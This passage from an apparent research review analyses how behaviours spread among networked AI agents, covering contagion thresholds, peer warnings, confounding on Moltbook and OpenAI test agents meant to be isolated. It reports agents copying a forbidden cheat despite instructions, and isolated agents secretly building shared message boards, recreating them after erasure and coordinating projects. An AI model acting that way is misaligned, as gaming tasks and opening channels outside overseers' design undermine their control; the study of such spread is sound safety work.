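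Their measurements of single agents suggest why no single graph will be fastest for every model. Both models had an S-shaped response to disagreement, but Gemini 1.5 Flash usually changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini could change when a minority did. A Gemini agent with 19 contacts would usually need at least 14 of them to disagree before it switched, so six that agree with it are usually enough to prevent a switch. If a fifth of the population holds the minority view and is scattered at random, each of its members has about four contacts who agree and will probably switch. If the same agents are grouped together in a clustered network, most of them have more than six such contacts and could keep their view for a very long time.

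Copies of GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, may leave the majority because a few of their contacts disagree, so a group that has nearly reached agreement can become divided again. A few such agents can delay unanimity even if 95% of the group agreed long before.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert told each agent what percentage of its peers disagreed but not why, so the thresholds measure only the effect of that percentage. The thresholds also depended on whether the agent was moving from yes to no or from no to yes. Both models are now old, so the exact thresholds matter less than the large difference between two widely used models.

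### How well warnings work

In these experiments, a short warning had a larger effect than any change to the graph. In Vaid's networks, warnings from the honest agents kept cheating to 12%, compared with 30% without them.

Experiments by Vaid's team help explain the size of the effect. Agents saw the unlabelled work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. With one warning 12 did, and with two only 2 did. If each agent that cheats can influence five more neighbours, these rates correspond to reproduction numbers of roughly 3.8, 0.75 and 0.13. One warning per agent is therefore enough to bring the reproduction number below the threshold of 1, provided that the warning reaches everyone who sees the cheat.

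In the networks, the warnings may not have reached every agent. A quarter of the agents were honest ones planted in the network, so each agent had an average of 1.5 of them among its six neighbours. If the honest agents were placed at random and each agent saw only its neighbours' warnings, about one agent in six would have seen none. These missing warnings, together with agents that cheated without copying anyone, could account for the remaining 12%.

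Timing and placement also mattered. After the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. An honest agent's note in the record above its own code had almost no effect. With the note, 78 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81 without it. Operators who rely on agents to warn one another should therefore make sure automatic checks don't approve work before the warnings arrive.

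Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a different kind of warning in their chain of pairs. They added a paragraph about self-spreading patterns of thought to the receiving agent's instructions, which protected the agent almost completely. In many meetings, the warned agent persuaded the carrier to delete the message from its own instructions. The warning thus lowered the chance of adoption and shortened the time that carriers kept the message, which are separate factors in Niu and colleagues' formula for the growth of a false claim.

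The warning may not protect against ordinary errors. The messages in the chain included an open request to pass them on, so agents could easily recognise them once warned. A wrong contract date comes with no such request and looks like any other fact. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had instructions that explicitly forbade the cheat, yet most models still copied it after seeing a teammate succeed with it. A message naming the particular fault helped, but someone has to find the fault before such a message can be sent.

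## Observations of agent networks in use

Logs of a running system record what each agent wrote and when. If agent A posts a phrase on Monday and agent B posts it on Tuesday, B may have copied A, or both may have produced the phrase because they run on the same model. An engineer who wants to stop the phrase from spreading needs to know which happened, because silencing A helps only if other agents are copying A.

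### Copying and common causes

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have followed Joey's example. Or they may have become friends because both enjoy thrills, an example of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form links. Or the bridge may be collapsing, so that jumping is safer than staying. Holding Joey back would keep Ian from jumping only if Ian was imitating Joey.

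They proved that observation alone can't, in general, separate influence from homophily based on an unrecorded trait. For AI agents, that trait could be the underlying model. If agent A used a phrase yesterday, A probably runs on a model that favours it. If links tend to join agents on the same model, A's neighbour B probably runs on it too, so B is more likely to use the phrase today. B's posts then resemble A's earlier ones even if B never read them.

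The effect can be large. Suppose half the agents on a platform run on a model that uses a phrase on 30% of days, and the other half on a model that uses it on 2% of days. Every link joins two agents on the same model, and no agent copies another. An agent whose neighbour used the phrase yesterday will use it today 28% of the time, compared with 14% for an agent whose neighbour did not. Exposure appears to double adoption, even though it has no influence on it. Comparing only agents on the same model would remove the difference, but this requires knowing which model each agent runs on.

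Some researchers have tried to separate influence from similarity by using one-way links. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should flow mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared trait might seem to affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who formed friendships partly by similarity and never influenced one another. The estimated effects in the two directions still differed, and the difference had the same sign in about 77% of 5,000 runs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

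Copying can also be mistaken for a common cause. In another of their simulations, people repeatedly copied a random neighbour's choice, and links mostly joined people of the same type. Choices were unrelated to type at the start, but after a while an observer could predict one from the other. Similarly, if agents running on the same model mostly talk to each other, a phrase that spreads among them by copying could appear to come from the model itself.

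Researchers studying people rarely have the data to rule out such errors. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) states that controlling for every source of homophily takes extremely rich data and is generally not possible. Operators of AI agents are better placed, since they can log each agent's model, its instructions and everything that enters its context. These logs can rule out some explanations, because an agent can't have copied a message it never received. Accurate timestamps also rule out copying from later posts.

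Random assignment gives even stronger evidence. If a platform shows a post to a randomly chosen half of its agents, both halves have the same mix of models and see the same news, so a difference in adoption must come from the post. An operator can also rerun an agent with one message deleted from its context to see whether that message affected what the agent did.

### The graph of Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. As on the discussion site Reddit, agents post in topical forums, comment and vote. They typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at intervals to carry out a checklist. By early May, about 179,000 agents had written 3.1 million posts. The platform's public archive contains their posts and comments but no log of what each agent read.

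In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) linked two agents whenever one commented on something the other had written. After three and a half days, the graph had 5,981 agents, and over 97% of them belonged to one connected part. The average path was 2.91 links, almost the same as the 2.85 expected in a random graph with as many links. The average clustering coefficient was 0.47, more than a hundred times the random value, so Moltbook was already a small world by these measures.

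Short paths in this graph are weaker evidence of spread than they appear. A comment is evidence that the commenter received the post, but not that the author read the comment. Holtz ignored the direction of links when measuring paths, although only about 20% of links were reciprocated. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found reciprocity of 3.3% over the first 40 days, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms, and found that 91% of authors never commented under their own posts. Many of the short paths are therefore not routes a message could have taken. The graph also leaves out real contacts, because agents can read posts without commenting.

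In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) collected the comments of 17,417 agents up to 2 February and found that a tenth of the agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. These agents had the largest proven readership, so a false claim in one of their posts would have reached many others.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, drew a separate graph for each day and found that the most influential agents kept changing. An operator who monitors only the agents that were most influential the day before could therefore miss new ones.

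Conversations were also very short. In Holtz's data, a comment drew 0.07 replies on average. In a branching process with that reproduction number, each direct comment on a post would produce an average of 1.08 comments, counting itself, which matches the actual count. An idea that could travel only down a chain of replies would die out almost at once. It could still spread if agents that read it repeated it in their own posts, but researchers have to compare texts to find such cases.

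### Phrases that many agents share

Exact copies of earlier messages made up 34% of everything agents wrote in Holtz's sample. Holtz attributes 16% of all messages to seven templates, but the counts listed add up to 9,639 of about 129,000 messages, or 7.5%. Several of the templates advertised cryptocurrencies.

Two agents are unlikely to write the same long advertisement independently, so these texts almost certainly had common sources. But agents may not have passed them on, since a person running a script on several accounts would produce the same duplicates without any agent reading another's post. Language models also usually rephrase what they pass on, so if agents had retold the advertisements, there should be many near-copies. Among the distinct messages, only 0.2% of pairs shared more than half their vocabulary.

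Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for shorter repeated phrases among 90,704 agents over about three weeks. They counted a set of posts as a cascade if the posts shared a sequence of two to five words and came from at least two agents. They treated the earliest post as the source and every later user of the sequence as an adopter. They found 10,323 cascades with 8.6 million adoptions, or about 95 per agent.

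Even agents that never read one another would produce many such cascades. For example, "my human" appeared in roughly 9% of messages in Holtz's sample. The phrase meets the definition of a cascade because it has two words and many agents used it, but they could have picked it up from their training or instructions. A shared sequence of five unusual words would be better evidence that agents copied one another, but the results combine phrases of all lengths.

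Yee and Koh also found that cascade sizes follow a power law, with many small cascades and a few enormous ones. Common origin would probably produce this pattern too. In ordinary language a few words and phrases are extremely common and most are rare, so the number of users per phrase would vary widely even if nobody copied.

Their adoption curve is more informative in principle, because it relates adoption to the number of earlier exposures *x*. The fitted probability *P* satisfies

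$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=-4.88+0.328\,x-0.0074\,x^2$$

They also fitted a Cox model, which estimates how exposure changes the rate of adoption at any moment among agents that have not yet adopted. Each further exposure multiplied the rate by 0.528, a fall of 47%.

| Earlier exposures | Probability of adoption (curve) | Rate of adoption compared with no exposure (Cox model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | 1 |
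| 1 | 1.0% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 8.8% | 0.002 |

The two models give opposite results. On the curve, adoption is about 12 times as likely after ten exposures as after none, but in the Cox model the adoption rate falls to about a six-hundredth of its starting value. Yee and Koh interpret both results as saturation, in which each further exposure has less effect than the one before. The curve fits that description only on the equation's logarithmic scale. The probability itself rises faster with each exposure up to about the twelfth, the pattern they say marks threshold contagion. It peaks at 22 exposures and then falls.

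Both results could arise without copying. Busy agents probably read and write more posts, so they would see a phrase more often and use more phrases. This could explain the rising curve. The Cox result could come from the order in which agents drop out of the comparison. Agents inclined to use a phrase do so early, and those left after many exposures are mostly agents that would never use it or have stopped posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 93% of agents with at least five posts or comments had gone silent before the end of their study. If the Cox model kept these silent agents in the comparison, they would have accumulated exposures without being able to adopt the phrase.

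The archive doesn't record which model each agent runs on, so nobody can correct for shared models, the most obvious common cause of similar posts. A partial check would be to have the same kinds of agents write posts without access to Moltbook and count the "cascades" that appear in their text. Only the excess over that count on Moltbook could be due to copying.

### Tests for influence

Li, Li and Zhou looked for changes in an agent after it commented on another agent's post, since the comment showed that it had received the post. They compared what the agent wrote before and after commenting, using, for example, the 20 posts on either side. If the other agent's post had influenced it, its later posts should resemble that post more than its earlier ones did. As a baseline, they repeated the comparison with random posts from the same day to account for topics that interest the whole platform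 at once.

The average change was close to zero and hardly differed from the baseline. Votes had no visible effect either. Agents moved no closer to their own most popular posts than they did when the researchers shuffled the scores.

This is the best evidence that Moltbook's agents rarely shifted one another's interests, because we know which post each agent was exposed to and there is a comparison group. It is less informative about cases where an agent repeats something only once. Suppose an agent's posts normally have a similarity of 0.2 to a post it commented on. If one of its next 20 posts repeats that post word for word, the average rises only to 0.24. If a small share of comments led to one such repetition, the overall average would barely move, even though that would be enough for a false claim to spread.

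A forum may develop its own language because of which agents join and stay, rather than because they influence one another. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 forums over 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them and less alike in 8, while the vocabularies of different forums grew apart. Agents that stayed for a long time did not become more alike. Newcomers already fitted the forum when they first posted, and agents that fitted well remained active for longer.

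A forum can therefore become more uniform even if none of its members changes, which is the homophily that Shalizi and Thomas warned about. The study rules out slow adaptation better than immediate copying, because a newcomer that read the forum and adjusted before its first post would appear in the data as compatible on arrival.

Negative sentiment did not spread far. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, classified 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments by sentiment. Negative posts drew 1.54 comments on average, 3.6 times as many as neutral ones. Replies to negative messages were negative 30% of the time, compared with 20% for all comments. Some of that difference may come from the topic, since agents that reply negatively to a post about a security breach might have written just as negatively about the breach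 on their own.

Even if a negative post caused every negative reply to it, the negativity would soon stop spreading, because each negative post would lead to about 0.46 negative comments and comments drew only about 0.13 replies each. Ben Chaabane and colleagues also looked for delayed spread and found that the mood of posts correlated almost equally with the mood of comments on the same day and the next. They take this as little evidence of contagion. A slow trend across the whole platform would produce the same pattern.

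Political propaganda shows a similar pattern. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026) classified 1% of 673,127 posts as political propaganda, and 50 agents wrote about half of those posts. Of the comments under propaganda posts, 6.6% were also political propaganda, compared with 2.1% under posts that were neither political nor propaganda. At about eight comments per post, each propaganda post drew roughly half a propaganda comment on average, which is below the threshold of 1 even if the posts caused all of those comments. This estimate leaves out any new posts that readers wrote elsewhere.

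*The Moltbook Files* (2026) likewise describes interactions between agents as weak and reports little evidence of lasting memory or relationships. Other studies disagree about whether Moltbook's agents have long-term memory at all. Memory matters for spread because, in experiments with chains of agents, a message travelled much further when agents saved it where they would read it again. Influence could therefore be stronger among agents with better memories or a shared task than it is on Moltbook.

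### One instruction file, many operators

Every Moltbook agent receives the same instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that an agent fetches a checklist from the platform's server, every 30 minutes in the later versions, and carries it out step by step. A change to the checklist can alter the behaviour of thousands of agents on the same day. Someone who didn't know about the checklist could easily mistake the change in behaviour for a very fast cascade.

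The largest forum, called "general", is a likely example. It held 63% of all posts and was the only forum named in the code examples of all 41 archived versions of the instruction files. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the concentration partly to that default and partly to accounts that flooded the forum with cryptocurrency posts.

They also compared behaviour before and after six changes to the files. When the platform limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day posts and comments fell from 33 to 4. Because the dates of such changes are known, they can help researchers distinguish the effects of new instructions from copying between agents. Copied behaviour should reach an agent's readers before it reaches strangers, whereas a new instruction takes effect at each agent's next check, regardless of its neighbours.

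Knowing the date of a change isn't enough to show what it caused, though. After the general forum banned cryptocurrency promotion, such posts fell by 83%, from about 24,000 a day to 4,200, but their share of the forum's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Posts on other subjects must therefore have fallen by about 79%, so something besides the ban caused most of the drop.

People are another common cause. An owner can read about a topic on another website and tell an agent to post about it. If thousands of owners do so, the topic spreads across Moltbook through links between people, which no graph of the agents includes.

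Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human influence on agents from the timing of their posts. An agent that follows its schedule posts at regular intervals, but a person can prompt it at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between each agent's posts by their mean. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 55% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced.

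A security breach shut the platform down for 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the platform reopened, 88% of the authors were irregular posters, compared with 37% overall. Li concludes that agents under close human control returned first.

Irregular timing does not reliably indicate human influence, however. An agent that posts exactly every four hours would score about 1.5 over 20 intervals if one of them included the shutdown, which would place it firmly among the agents classed as human-influenced. The platform also changed its recommended interval between checks during the study. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents and attributed it to scripts posting in rapid bursts rather than to human influence.

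Li also traced six topics that had attracted wide attention, such as claims of consciousness, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence by itself, because if each topic had started with an account chosen at random from the classified group, there would still be a 37% chance that none began with an autonomous one. Li cites better evidence from a researcher who traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

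The clearest case of central control involves four accounts that wrote 32% of all comments in Li's data, often within a second of one another. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. The pattern looks like one operator's script, but a graph of the comments would show four highly influential agents.

Estimates of the number of operators differ greatly. Li cites a security company's finding that about 17,000 human accounts were behind 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined agent profiles linked to 106,916 accounts on the social network X and found that nearly all the accounts had exactly one agent. The two counts cover different groups, and one person can hold several X accounts. Until researchers know which agents share an owner, they can't treat agreement among agents as independent.

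### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tests with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another, but some of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research investigated this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is more useful for studying spread than the Moltbook archive, because transcripts show roughly when each agent first read the board, first wrote to it and first joined a project there.

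The intended graph had no links between agents, so any bound on reach calculated from it would have confined a message to the agent that wrote it. But about 1,200 agents used the board within five days, and because each could read what the others had written, the board linked up to 720,000 pairs of agents. The theorems on reach don't give useful bounds if the graph omits channels that agents use.

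Removing a board did not restore the intended graph for long. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents in the new tests had started two more. The agent that founded the main board did not know about the other, so copies of a model in the same situation had come up with the same idea separately. An engineer could not have prevented this by stopping one agent from telling the rest.

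The main board grew fastest in its first three hours, then slowed. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on it, and after six hours 76 had. Assuming exponential growth within each period, the number doubled about every half hour in the first three hours and about every six hours in the next three. From then until the end of 13 July, it doubled about every 29 hours on average, though the final count may include agents that only read the board.

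No single reproduction number fits this curve, and much of it may not reflect transmission. Agents usually found the board while searching for a way out of a task they could not solve, not because another agent had invited them. OpenAI had started many of them at about the same time, so they probably got stuck at about the same time. It then launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, and many more agents joined. This increase occurred because there were more agents to find the board, but an analyst who saw only the total might have concluded that the board had become more contagious.

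Joining the board's main project is closer to adoption as the term is used for messages. On 11 July, the share of the board's users taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 agents active in that period. Agents that arrived while the project was under way joined quickly. The transcripts show that agents joined after reading the board and often explained their decision by referring to what others had posted, so the evidence for copying is much stronger here than on Moltbook.

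The acceptance rate of over 90% cannot be used as a general transmission probability, because about 95% of the agents were copies of one research model and they faced similar tasks. The rate shows that this proposal suited this model, but it is weak evidence about other proposals or other models. OpenAI also selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board, so the investigators had no comparison group of similar agents that never saw it. They still judged that the agents together achieved things that even long-running single agents probably could not have.

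The decline was also misleading. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and activity on the board fell soon afterwards. The investigators attributed the stoppage to an outside process that shut the agents down. Fitting a model to the number of active participants would have confused this with loss of interest and produced a high estimate of the rate at which agents drop the message. To avoid both errors, an analyst needs every agent's start and stop times, and should divide the new adoptions in each hour by the number of agents that were running and had not yet adopted.
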